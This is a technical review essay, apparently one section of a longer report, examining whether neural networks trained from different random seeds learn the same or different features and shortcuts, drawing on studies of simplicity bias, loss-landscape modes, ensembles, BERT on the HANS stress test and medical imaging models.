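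Their experiments also suggest that a feature's strength is different from its simplicity. They added one bright pixel, whose position revealed the label, to each image of a handwritten digit. A single pixel is about as simple as a feature can be, but at the original brightness a network trained by gradient descent relied more on the digit. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the dominant feature and the network did worse on digits without the pixel. If this holds more widely, members of an ensemble converge on the feature with the strongest early gradient, which is often, but not necessarily, the simplest.

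### Where training ends in a very wide network

An early lead would matter less if long training eventually led the network to use the other features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* works out where training ends for a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many units. In the datasets it considers, one feature separates the classes with a single cut, while any number of others need more cuts. Within each class, the features vary independently of one another.

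According to the theorem, if training converges, it converges to one particular network. Half of the hidden units respond to positive values of the linear feature, the other half respond to negative values, and none puts weight on any other input. This holds however many other features there are, even if they are perfectly predictive. However, the linear feature's values must be at least 1 away from zero, on a scale where the harder features have one label at 0 and the other at −1 and +1.

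This result assumes infinite width, which limits what we can learn from it about seeds. With infinitely many units, the starting weights have the same overall distribution whatever the seed, so there is no variation between seeds to explain. The theorem shows that the linear feature is a stable end point of training, but it does not show how closely two finite networks will agree.

In the paper's experiments, the researchers independently trained pairs of networks with 100 hidden units on four image datasets, including Waterbirds and MNIST-CIFAR. Within each class, the correlation between the two networks' scores was above 99% on every dataset. The less accurate network in each pair also made, on average, at least 93% of the more accurate network's mistakes. These networks are finite, and two of the datasets are versions of Imagenette, a collection of ordinary photographs, so the results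 give some evidence of convergence outside designed data. However, all the networks received their inputs from the same pretrained image network, which had already determined what features were available and how strong each one was.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs describe trends as networks or inputs grow, and some of their constants are enormous. Taken literally, the proof by Shah and colleagues requires more than $10^{300}$ input numbers. Their experiments used 50, and the theorem is a plausible account of real training because of those experiments.

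Most of the proofs also assume small starting weights, and this assumption could matter. In the race, if the stronger feature starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, a feature half as strong can win with an initial weight only 3.2 times as large. In experiments on slab data, however, making the starting weights ten times larger did not change which feature won. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* does include a theorem for networks whose weights hardly move during training, but it covers just one artificial dataset, in which the linear feature is at least seven times as large as the others.

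Proofs with weaker assumptions about the data tend to have weaker conclusions. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) makes no assumptions about the dataset's structure. It shows that, when the weights are small, a simpler function that doesn't depend on the number of hidden units approximates how the network trains. This proves that a simplicity bias exists but doesn't identify the features the network learns.

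The theorem by Shah and colleagues also assumes batches of at least about d² examples, and the XOR theorem needs very large ones too. A seed controls the order in which examples arrive, among other things, and batches this large average out most of the randomness in that order. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that this randomness matters a great deal. In its model, gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the intended feature. In the paper's experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches did reduce reliance on colour. However, the theory depends on the assumption that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. Even if small batches do help the intended feature, they could help it in every run, and the ensemble members would then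 still agree, but on a different feature.

Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for large modern networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* covers only networks with one hidden layer because mathematicians understand the end point of training for those but not for deeper ones, and Li and colleagues say a theory of how shortcuts form in deep networks is still lacking. Depth could change which feature a network comes to rely on. In the small models, the strength of each feature is a fixed property of the data. A deep network has to build a feature such as a cow's outline from edges and curves in its earlier layers, so the feature's strength depends on what those layers have learned so far, which may differ from one seed to the next.

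## The case that different seeds find different functions

Averaging predictions would change nothing if every member of an ensemble computed the same function, but in practice it usually helps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained ten ResNet-34s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks differed only in their seeds, and each fitted the training images almost perfectly. Their mean test accuracy was 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, while the ensemble's was 76.9%.

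Size doesn't explain the gain. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten networks as a single large network, it scored only 68.9%. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, averaging didn't help when every member relied on the same noisy feature. So networks trained on real photographs must differ in some way that affects their answers. Supporters of the divergence view argue that each seed leads to a different function, and some argue that it also leads to different features.

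### The loss landscape

Fort and colleagues wanted to know why ensembles usually beat Bayesian neural networks, especially on data unlike the training data. They describe training in terms of a loss landscape, a map on which each point is one setting of all the network's weights and the height is the loss at that setting. The seed determines the starting point, and gradient descent moves downhill from there. A real network has millions of weights, so the map has millions of dimensions instead of two, and it contains many low places.

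Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, so renumbering a network's hidden units doesn't produce a new mode. They hypothesized that networks trained from different random seeds reach different modes, while popular Bayesian methods explore the area around only one.

The main experiments used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes: a small convolutional network (64% test accuracy), a medium one (71%) and a ResNet20 (90%). Some were repeated with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each experiment compared three sources of variety: checkpoints, subspace samples and new random seeds. Checkpoints are copies of one network saved at different moments of a single training run. Subspace samples are variants of one trained network, made by moving its weights in a random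 direction, switching off some of its units, or drawing new weights from bell curves fitted to its weights late in training. With a new seed, the network is trained again from a different random start.

### Fresh seeds against variants of one network

The weights of networks from different seeds were nearly orthogonal, meaning the cosine of the angle between two networks' lists of weights was close to zero. This alone proves little, because two long lists of random numbers are nearly orthogonal too.

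The predictions are better evidence. Checkpoints and subspace samples mostly gave the same labels as the network they came from, even when their weights had moved a long way. Networks from fresh seeds gave noticeably different labels. Raw disagreement can mislead here, because two inaccurate networks have more room to disagree than two accurate ones. Fort and colleagues therefore divide it by the error rate:

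$$\text{score} = \frac{d}{1-a}$$

where d is the disagreement between a network and a reference network on the test images, and a is the network's accuracy. Take two networks that are each 90% accurate. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the score is 0. If they never err on the same image, they disagree on 20% of images and the score is 2. Fort and colleagues also work out the case in which the mistakes are unrelated. With ten classes and accuracies a and a*, the disagreement is then

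$$d = a(1-a^*) + a^*(1-a) + \tfrac{8}{9}(1-a)(1-a^*)$$

which comes to 18.9% for the two networks, a score of about 1.9.

Networks trained from fresh seeds did not reach this limit, so they shared more mistakes than chance would produce. Some overlap is expected because some images are hard. But on all three datasets, these networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the subspace methods. Their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks, which is a reason not to base the convergence view on experiments with very small networks, such as those Teney and colleagues ran on collages.

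Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the data order separately. Both changes caused some disagreement, but changing the starting weights caused more.

They then tested images unlike the training data. One test set, CIFAR-10-C, contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five intensities. They measured how far the members' predicted probabilities differed using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all members give the same probabilities. The divergence was highest for fresh seeds, and the gap widened as the corruption got worse. For the medium network on photographs of house numbers, it was 0.384 for fresh seeds, 0.153 for checkpoints from one run, and 0.034 to 0.155 for the subspace samples. This helps explain why ensembles do well on shifted data, because averaging networks that all make the same overconfident prediction would leave the overconfidence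 in place.

These experiments establish that seeds find different functions, but not that the functions use different features. Fort and colleagues did not test reliance on any particular feature. A house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so testing on house numbers resembles testing on the uncoloured zeros of Wimmer and colleagues, where networks that had probably all learned colour still gave conflicting answers. Blurring a photograph of a cow makes both the cow and the grass harder to see, but it doesn't put the two cues in conflict, as a photograph of a cow on sand does.

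### Paths between solutions

Using an approach from earlier research, Fort and colleagues found a curved path through the loss landscape between two independently trained networks, along which the loss stayed low. Accuracy hardly changed along the path, but the predictions did. The near-optimal set therefore contains a continuous range of different functions between the two networks, all with about the same score.

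A straight path is a stricter test. To walk along it, one mixes the two lists of weights in varying proportions, $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$, and measures the loss of each mixture. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss rises above a straight line between the losses at the two ends:

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

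If the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they lie in the same basin. Two networks trained from different seeds usually have a high barrier between them. One trivial reason is that the hidden unit that responds to wheels may be number 7 in one network and number 12 in the other, so mixing their weights scrambles both.

According to Yunis, researchers first found straight low-loss paths between small networks with the same starting weights. Larger networks had such paths only if they shared a short period of training before their runs separated. Others then conjectured that any two solutions would lie in one basin once their hidden units were matched. That would favour the convergence view if it were true of standard networks, but Yunis reports that the matching fails for them, though it works for very wide ones.

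Even a shared basin wouldn't show that two networks compute the same function. Yunis trained many networks that shared an early part of their training and found that almost any mixture of the resulting weights had a lower loss than the networks themselves. Yet for networks that did not fit the training data perfectly, the set of training examples that all of them classified correctly was much smaller than their individual accuracy would suggest. (That count shrinks as one adds networks, so it exaggerates how much any two of them differ.)

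### Do separate basins mean separate features?

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) connected basins directly to features in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call a network invariant to a change in the input if the change doesn't raise its loss, and two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. A network that ignores the background and one that ignores the animal are mechanistically dissimilar, even if both label every ordinary photograph correctly.

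In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the label. ResNet-18s trained with the box relied on it, while those trained without it relied on the photograph. The researchers checked this by moving the box at random and by swapping the photograph behind it. They could join the two kinds of network by a curved low-loss path, but every straight path crossed a barrier of higher loss, even after they tried to match up the hidden units. They conjecture that if a barrier remains after accounting for symmetries such as reordering the hidden units, the two networks use different mechanisms, and they prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer. The reverse need not hold, because networks that use different features of similar complexity may still be joined by a straight path without a barrier.

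If the conjecture is right, a barrier between networks trained from two seeds would suggest that they had learned different features. However, a barrier might also remain because the matching procedure failed to find the right renumbering. The experiment also doesn't show that changing the seed leads networks to learn different features, because Lubana and colleagues made their networks differ by changing the training data. They write that networks trained on the same dataset "often exhibit similar biases", citing Shah and colleagues.

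Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, varied only the seed and worked with text. The main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", while "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. In the training data, a sentence that repeats the words of the first one usually follows from it, so word overlap is a shortcut. A stress test called HANS contains conflict inputs, which are sentence pairs in which all the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

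Juneja and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, after further training on this task. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed set only the starting weights of a new final layer and the order of the training examples. To group the networks, the researchers used ordinary held-out data to measure the highest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between each pair. The networks fell into two clusters, with 12 in the smaller one.

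| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The held-out scores were almost the same, but the networks in the smaller cluster followed word overlap nearly all the time. Those in the larger cluster did worse on pairs in which the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as when "The dog barked" follows "If the dog barked, the cat ran". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster is sensitive to grammar, and to shortcuts based on grammar, while the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

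More training probably wouldn't have brought the clusters together. As networks trained on a second task, recognizing paraphrased questions, those near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those in the middle of either cluster became more firmly separated.

This is the only study in this section that both varied the seed alone and tested reliance on a dominant shortcut. Different seeds led to different strategies, and ordinary accuracy barely differed. But random guessing would score 50% on the misleading pairs, and even the larger cluster averaged 30%, so most networks in both clusters still relied heavily on word overlap. The seed seems to have affected how much networks relied on word overlap, and which other shortcuts they used with it, more than whether they used shortcuts at all.

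The split is also less clear for other tasks and models. The two clusters for the paraphrase task differed only slightly on the relevant stress test (0.436 against 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1). On a task about grammatical sentences, one network out of 48 stood apart from the rest and generalized better. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters.

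### Several sufficient features for each class

Allen-Zhu and Li offer a theory of why networks trained from different seeds should learn different functions from photographs. They note that a person can recognize a car by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most pictures show all of these, but a picture taken from the front may hide the wheels. They call such data "multi-view".

Their simplest example has two classes, with features $v_1$ and $v_2$ for class 1 and $v_3$ and $v_4$ for class 2. In 80% of the images, both features of the correct class are present. Another 10% contain only the first, and the last 10% contain only the second. Each image also contains a faint trace of one feature from the wrong class, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

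Training on these data goes as follows:

1. Early on, the network learns one feature for each class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$. This is enough to classify 90% of the training images: the 80% with both features and half of the rest.
2. Gradient starvation sets in, and those images contribute almost nothing further to training.
3. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network $v_2$ and $v_4$. It memorizes them from their random noise instead.
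4. Training accuracy is now 100%, but test accuracy is 90%, because memorized noise is no help with new images.

The random starting weights determine which feature of each pair the network learns, each with probability one half. A network trained from a second seed may therefore learn $v_2$ where the first learned $v_1$. An image that contains only $v_2$ gets a strong score from the members that learned $v_2$ and almost nothing from the others, so when the ensemble averages these scores, the first group determines its prediction.

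An ensemble of five misclassifies an image with only one feature if none of its members has learned that feature, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Single-feature images make up 20% of the data, so the expected error is about 0.6%, compared with 10% for one network. Two members disagree on half of these images, or 10% of all images, which gives a score of 1 on the scale that Fort and colleagues use. They never disagree on an image with both features, even if they use different ones, so in this model disagreement on held-out data reveals only the differences between members that affect the answer.

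Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks and data with many classes. If a fraction μ of the images have one strong feature instead of two, a single network has an error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ with high probability, and the average of a fairly small number of networks has an error of at most 0.001μ. The narrow range for single networks fits the observation that different seeds usually have almost the same accuracy in practice.

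The theory also has some experimental support. Heatmaps show that ten ResNet-34s relied on different parts of the same pictures of cars. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li gave new networks only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network as input. For one architecture, this reduced the accuracy of single networks from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the accuracy of ensembles only from 79.6% to 78.2%. This suggests that the information needed to recognize an object is spread over many channels, and that an ensemble recovers most of what its members miss individually. By contrast, ensembles brought no consistent improvement on artificial data without this structure, drawn from bell curves.

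A further experiment suggests that single networks have the capacity to learn the features they miss. A ResNet-34 trained to reproduce the ensemble's predicted probabilities scored 73.7%, compared with 71.7% for one trained on the plain labels. According to the theory, this works because an ensemble gives "cat" a slightly higher probability when a headlight looks like a cat's eye, and a network can match that probability only by learning the feature behind it.

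### Why the theory doesn't contradict the slab experiments

All of the features in the multi-view theory are equally simple, and each is as useful as its partner. Allen-Zhu and Li call them "symmetric" and contrast them with the features in earlier work, where one was easy to memorize and the other generalized. Shah and colleagues also found that different seeds led to different features when the features were equally simple, so the two sides agree on this case. The multi-view theory doesn't cover datasets in which one feature is much simpler than the rest.

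It does allow one feature to be consistently stronger than its partner, within limits, and the random start can still reverse the order in which the network learns them. In the race between two features in the previous section, a feature half as strong as its rival almost never won. The difference comes from the activation function. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU whose output near zero grows with the fourth power of its input, so a small weight w on a feature of strength a grows in proportion to its cube:

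$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,w^3, \qquad t \approx \frac{1}{2a\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the initial weight and t is the time the weight takes to become large. A feature half as strong now arrives first if its initial weight is 1.4 times as large, instead of 32 times. If both initial weights come from the same bell curve, the weaker feature wins in 39% of seeds instead of 0.08%. With 100 hidden units, the largest initial weight decides the race, and the share falls to about 4%. A feature 95% as strong still wins in about 45% of seeds.

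So part of the dispute depends on how steeply small weights grow. Ordinary ReLUs are not smoothed in this way, which favours the earlier race. But depth could also produce cubic growth, because in a chain of four trained layers, the gradient for a weight in one layer is proportional to the product of the weights in the other three. This is only a rough argument, since the features in a real deep network share most of their layers, but it gives a reason to think that theorems about networks with one hidden layer understate the seed's influence.

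### Counting the features that networks share

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tried to count how many networks learn each feature of real photographs. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on random subsets of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, so some differences between the networks may come from the data as well as the seed.

They ran the test images through each network and recorded the activity of the last layer before the labels. They then used principal component analysis to find the few independent directions along which this activity varied most, and counted each direction as a feature. Two directions in different networks counted as the same feature if their activity rose and fell together across the test images. An image counted as containing a feature if its activity in that direction was high enough.

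A few features were very common, while most were rare. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared more features also tended to make more of the same mistakes, which suggests that the features are related to the networks' answers.

Under the multi-view theory, every member should get the images with the most features right. But Jiang and colleagues found that the networks agreed most on images with few features, and that the images on which they differed tended to have many rare ones. They propose that an image contains either a few dominant features, which most networks learn, or many rare features, of which each network learns a different selection.

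This proposal is compatible with both views. Grass appears in most photographs of cows, so nearly every network would learn it, and the seeds would differ only in the rare features. The ensemble would then gain accuracy on unusual photographs but still misclassify a cow on the beach as a camel. This example is an extrapolation, because Jiang and colleagues didn't identify what their features represent or test whether any were shortcuts. Their method may also overstate the differences among rare features. When several directions vary by similar small amounts, principal component analysis can divide the same activity into different directions in each network, and the method would then count shared information as separate features.

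### Joining what several seeds have learned

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, joined the last-layer features of several networks that differed only in their seeds into one long list, then trained a linear classifier on that list for a new task. This avoided the need to match features one by one. If the networks had all learned the same features, the longer list would be no more useful than the features of a single network.

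They define this precisely. Let $C_P^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach on distribution P with the features in Φ. Then $\Phi_1$ contains information that is missing from $\Phi_2$ if adding it helps:

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) < C_P^*(\Phi_2)$$

If training always found the lowest possible expected loss on a distribution P, the representations from any two runs would provably carry equivalent information about P. The proof doesn't extend to other distributions. In a dataset where every cow stands on grass, a feature for grass and a feature for the cow's shape carry equivalent information about the label, so a classifier that has one gains nothing from the other until it encounters an image where the two don't occur together, such as a cow on a beach.

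The main experiment used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and tested their representations on three other sets of photographs, including iNaturalist, which covers plant and animal species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 | 90.57 |
| One network four times as wide | 375 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 | 92.13 |
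| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 94 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 | 90.61 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately, then joined | 94 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 | 93.09 |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately, then joined | 235 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 | 93.75 |

On ImageNet, ten joined networks did about as well as the single wide one, but on iNaturalist they did almost 11 points better with fewer parameters. The number of features doesn't explain this gap, because four joined ResNet-50s give the linear classifier as many features as the wide network does and still beat it by nearly 8 points. The architecture doesn't explain it either, since the same four networks did worse when trained together. Separate runs had evidently learned different features, most of which had little effect on performance on the training distribution.

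Zhang and Bottou's explanation is close to gradient starvation. A feature that repeats information the network already has doesn't improve its training performance, so training has no reason to keep it. They support this with a small experiment on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that tends to remove redundant features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay scored 94.9% there, and its representation gave 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay the first figure was lower, at 91.4%, and the second was much higher, at 49.7%. (In the other direction, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the benefit was only three points.)

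This is the clearest evidence that different seeds learn different features on a large dataset of real photographs. However, a linear classifier can use any information in a representation, including features that hardly affect the original network's answers. Ten networks could all label cows by the grass and still differ in how well they represent horns, hooves and tails, and joining their representations would then help with a new task. Zhang and Bottou did not include conflict inputs, so their results don't rule this out.

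Yunis found both patterns in a single thesis. In the comparison described earlier, the ensemble's joined representations scored 29.8% on CIFAR-100, while a single network four times as wide scored 25.1%. But Yunis also writes that each run remains subject to simplicity bias. When Yunis trained a network on MNIST-CIFAR in the ordinary way, it relied almost entirely on the digit, as the networks trained by Shah and colleagues had.

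## Identical pipelines that behave differently after deployment

Zhang and Bottou's results don't show whether the networks they joined would have treated photographs differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues had already studied this question with more realistic systems. Their study, which appeared in 2020 and in revised form in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, covers photographs, medical images, text, hospital records and genetic risk scores. They retrained each system several times, changing almost nothing, and checked whether copies with the same held-out score behaved alike under conditions the held-out data did not cover.

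None of these results come from an actual deployment. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the two medical imaging systems as research pipelines meant as precursors to medical applications. They used stress tests in place of real use, and there is some evidence that good stress tests can serve this purpose. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), researchers edited medical images to imitate a change of scanner or of the patient's sex. The resulting changes in performance correlated at 0.95 with those on real images from the new setting.

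### The protocol

The researchers retrain a pipeline with a new seed and confirm that the networks get nearly the same held-out score, so ordinary validation gives no reason to prefer one of them. Then they run stress tests. Some score subgroups of the data separately, some use data from a shifted distribution, and some change one thing in an input and compare the outputs. Only the last kind directly measures which features a network relies on.

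Any two networks will differ a little on any test, so D'Amour and colleagues examine the variation in stress-test scores in three ways. They compare its size with the variation in held-out scores. They check whether a network's held-out score predicts its stress-test score. They also look for systematic differences, such as a consistent gap between networks that share an early stage of training and networks that don't.

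### Photographs

In the main vision experiment, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Mean accuracy on the standard test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and pixelation to the same images. On strongly pixelated images, mean accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about 11 points apart. Chance can't explain this spread. If each network had an independent 20% chance of getting each of the 50,000 test images right, the standard deviation would be under 0.2 points.

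A network that performed well on one type of corruption did not reliably perform well on the others, so a developer could not simply pick the most robust seed. Larger networks pretrained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern, even though only the seed for the final training stage varied.

Pixelated images, like the corrupted images that Fort and colleagues used, reveal little about shortcuts. ObjectNet is a better test because it shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, which removes some of the cues found in ImageNet photographs. Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on the labels of 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

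Most of this apparent increase in diversity comes from the increase in errors. The networks' accuracy on ObjectNet was only about 26%. Dividing disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues do, gives 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet. When networks are wrong three times out of four and have many labels to choose from, they can disagree often without any of them being right. Their accuracy on ObjectNet also varied by only about 0.2 points, so no seed was much better than the others at doing without the usual cues.

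### Medical images and hospital records

The first medical system detects eye disease caused by diabetes from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues tested it on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Networks trained with different random seeds varied more in performance on these images than their held-out scores suggested. If a hospital bought a new camera, its network could therefore perform better or worse than another network with the same validation score.

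The second system identifies skin conditions from photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy on particular skin types varied more. The statistical support is weaker here because splitting the test data by skin type leaves fewer images in each group, and because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from old photographs, probably with some errors.

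Small test sets can make seeds look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained BERT-base, the smaller of two versions of BERT, 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited test data, so about 93% of the variance came from the choice of test examples. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation was real. Without a similar calculation for the skin types, it is hard to say whether their results are more like those of BERT-base or BERT-large.

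The hospital system predicts acute kidney injury from electronic health records. These contain physiological signals, such as blood test results, and operational ones, such as when staff ordered the tests. Operational signals can be informative, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, but they depend on each hospital's habits. D'Amour and colleagues altered the operational signals while keeping the physiological ones, and found that the effect on predictions differed between nearly identical training runs.

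This experiment comes closer to testing shortcut reliance than the camera experiment does. The shortcut here, hospital routine, probably improves held-out accuracy, so we would expect every network to use it. The runs relied on it to different degrees, but the experiment doesn't show that any of them ignored it.

### Gender and occupation in BERT

In their text experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT from scratch with five different seeds, then trained each of the five networks 20 times on each task, using a different seed each time. This gave 100 networks per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning.

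The stress test checked for a shortcut based on gender. The researchers had the network score how similar the sentence "A nurse is walking" is to "A woman is walking" and to "A man is walking". Both pairs should get the same score, since the first sentence doesn't mention gender. If the network scores the pair with "woman" higher, it associates nurses with women. The researchers repeated this for many occupations and calculated the correlation between the differences in score and the share of women in each occupation according to US labour statistics.

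The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks. On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Held-out scores barely predicted which networks had the higher correlations. The pretraining seed did have a consistent effect, as networks that started from the same pretrained BERT tended to resemble each other.

Developers choosing among these networks would have good reason to care about the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. But every correlation is well above zero, so all 100 networks had learned associations that followed the occupational statistics, and no seed had avoided them. (A correlation also measures how closely the preferences follow the statistics, not how large they are. A network with tiny preferences could still have a correlation near 1.)

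### A hundred BERTs and fifteen traps

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran a similar experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Starting from one pretrained network, they trained the 100 BERTs that Juneja and colleagues later sorted into two clusters.

The networks behaved almost identically on ordinary held-out sentence pairs. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks chosen at random gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. A typical network made about 1,570 mistakes, so about a third of its mistakes were on pairs that every network got wrong. Some of those 526 pairs seem to be mislabeled in the dataset, and others require counting or knowledge of the world.

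HANS, the stress test for word overlap, has 15 kinds of conflict input, and McCoy and colleagues reported results for each separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of them, with example sentences written for this report. Guessing would score 50%.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Worst network | Mean | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge behind the lawyer saw the doctor. | The doctor saw the lawyer. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
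| Unless the lawyer left, the doctor slept. | The lawyer left. | 14 | 41 | 70 |
| The doctor saw the lawyer. | The lawyer saw the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The lawyer near the doctor slept. | The doctor slept. | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| The lawyer was helped by the doctor. | The lawyer helped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The judge left, or the lawyer slept. | The lawyer slept. | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The result in the third row became the best known. Some networks misclassified every example in which swapping the subject and object changes the meaning, while others classified about two-thirds of them correctly. This difference did not show up in held-out accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape has many low points that BERT is equally likely to reach in training.

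The last two rows fit the convergence view just as well. Nearly every network got nearly every passive sentence wrong. On at least nine of the 15 kinds of trap, even the best of the 100 networks scored below 50%. Among these networks, which had all learned to rely on overlap, the seed made a large difference to scores on some traps and almost none on others.

McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining as well would produce more variation. D'Amour and colleagues repeated it with five seeds, and the pretraining seed affected the results of their gender tests.

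### Distinct shortcuts, or one shortcut used to different degrees

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that networks whose training differs only in the random seed can learn different shortcuts. Their experiments firmly establish a weaker claim, that networks with equal held-out scores can behave quite differently when conditions change. Most of the experiments can't show that the networks depend on different features, which the stronger claim requires.

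Suppose two networks score a photograph by taking a weighted sum of a landscape cue and a shape cue, each between −1 (camel) and +1 (cow). Both give shape a weight of 1, but the first gives landscape a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 2. For a cow on bare sand, the scores are −3 + 1 = −2 and −2 + 1 = −1, so both networks classify it as a camel. If some grass grows through the sand, so that the landscape cue is only −0.4, the scores become −0.2 and +0.2. The first network still classifies the cow as a camel, but the second classifies it correctly. On a test set with many such photographs, their accuracies could be far apart, although both rely mainly on landscape.

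The gender correlations and most of the HANS results are consistent with this. A crossing pattern, in which one network beats another on one kind of conflict input but loses to it on a second kind, would be better evidence for distinct shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues found two clusters with this pattern among McCoy's BERTs. The cluster that did better on most overlap traps did worse on traps based on grammatical units. The corruptions in ImageNet-C also produced crossings, but those images do not isolate a feature.

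The clearest example of networks learning different rules comes from a small designed task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other only on word order. On sentences where the rules give different answers, a model that follows the structural rule scores 100% and one that follows word order scores 0%. With several mixtures of training data, the scores from 80 seeds clustered near these two extremes. Photographs and medical records are unlikely to present such a clear choice between two rules.

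Reruns can also understate how much of a model's behavior the pipeline leaves undetermined, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call them only a "conservative indicator". The near-perfect agreement on passive sentences is a reason to heed that caution.

### Medical imaging since 2025

In the largest medical follow-up, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 networks from the same pretrained weights and varied only the starting weights of the last layer.

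In the main experiments, a statistical test on overall accuracy could not distinguish the networks in each group of 50, with two exceptions among 1,000. Yet the networks often disagreed about individual patients. The share of images on which at least one of the 50 networks differed from the rest ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. Any two networks may disagree less often than that, since one differing network is enough for an image to count. The ultrasound dataset also has only 546 training images, and accuracy on it varied by up to 16 points for one architecture.

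Lockfisch and colleagues then let ensembles of up to ten networks abstain unless every member agreed. This made the remaining predictions more accurate on average. But the ensembles consistently misclassified some chest X-rays, and the researchers write that the members seem to "converge to the same systematic biases". Abstention can't catch these errors because an ensemble abstains only when its members disagree.

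The X-ray result suggests that the networks shared a shortcut but doesn't show it, because Lockfisch and colleagues did not test which features the networks used. The training data contained uncertain labels, which the researchers converted to "disease" for three conditions and to "no disease" for the rest. Wrong conversions could train all 50 networks to make the same mistake even if they relied on the right part of the lung.

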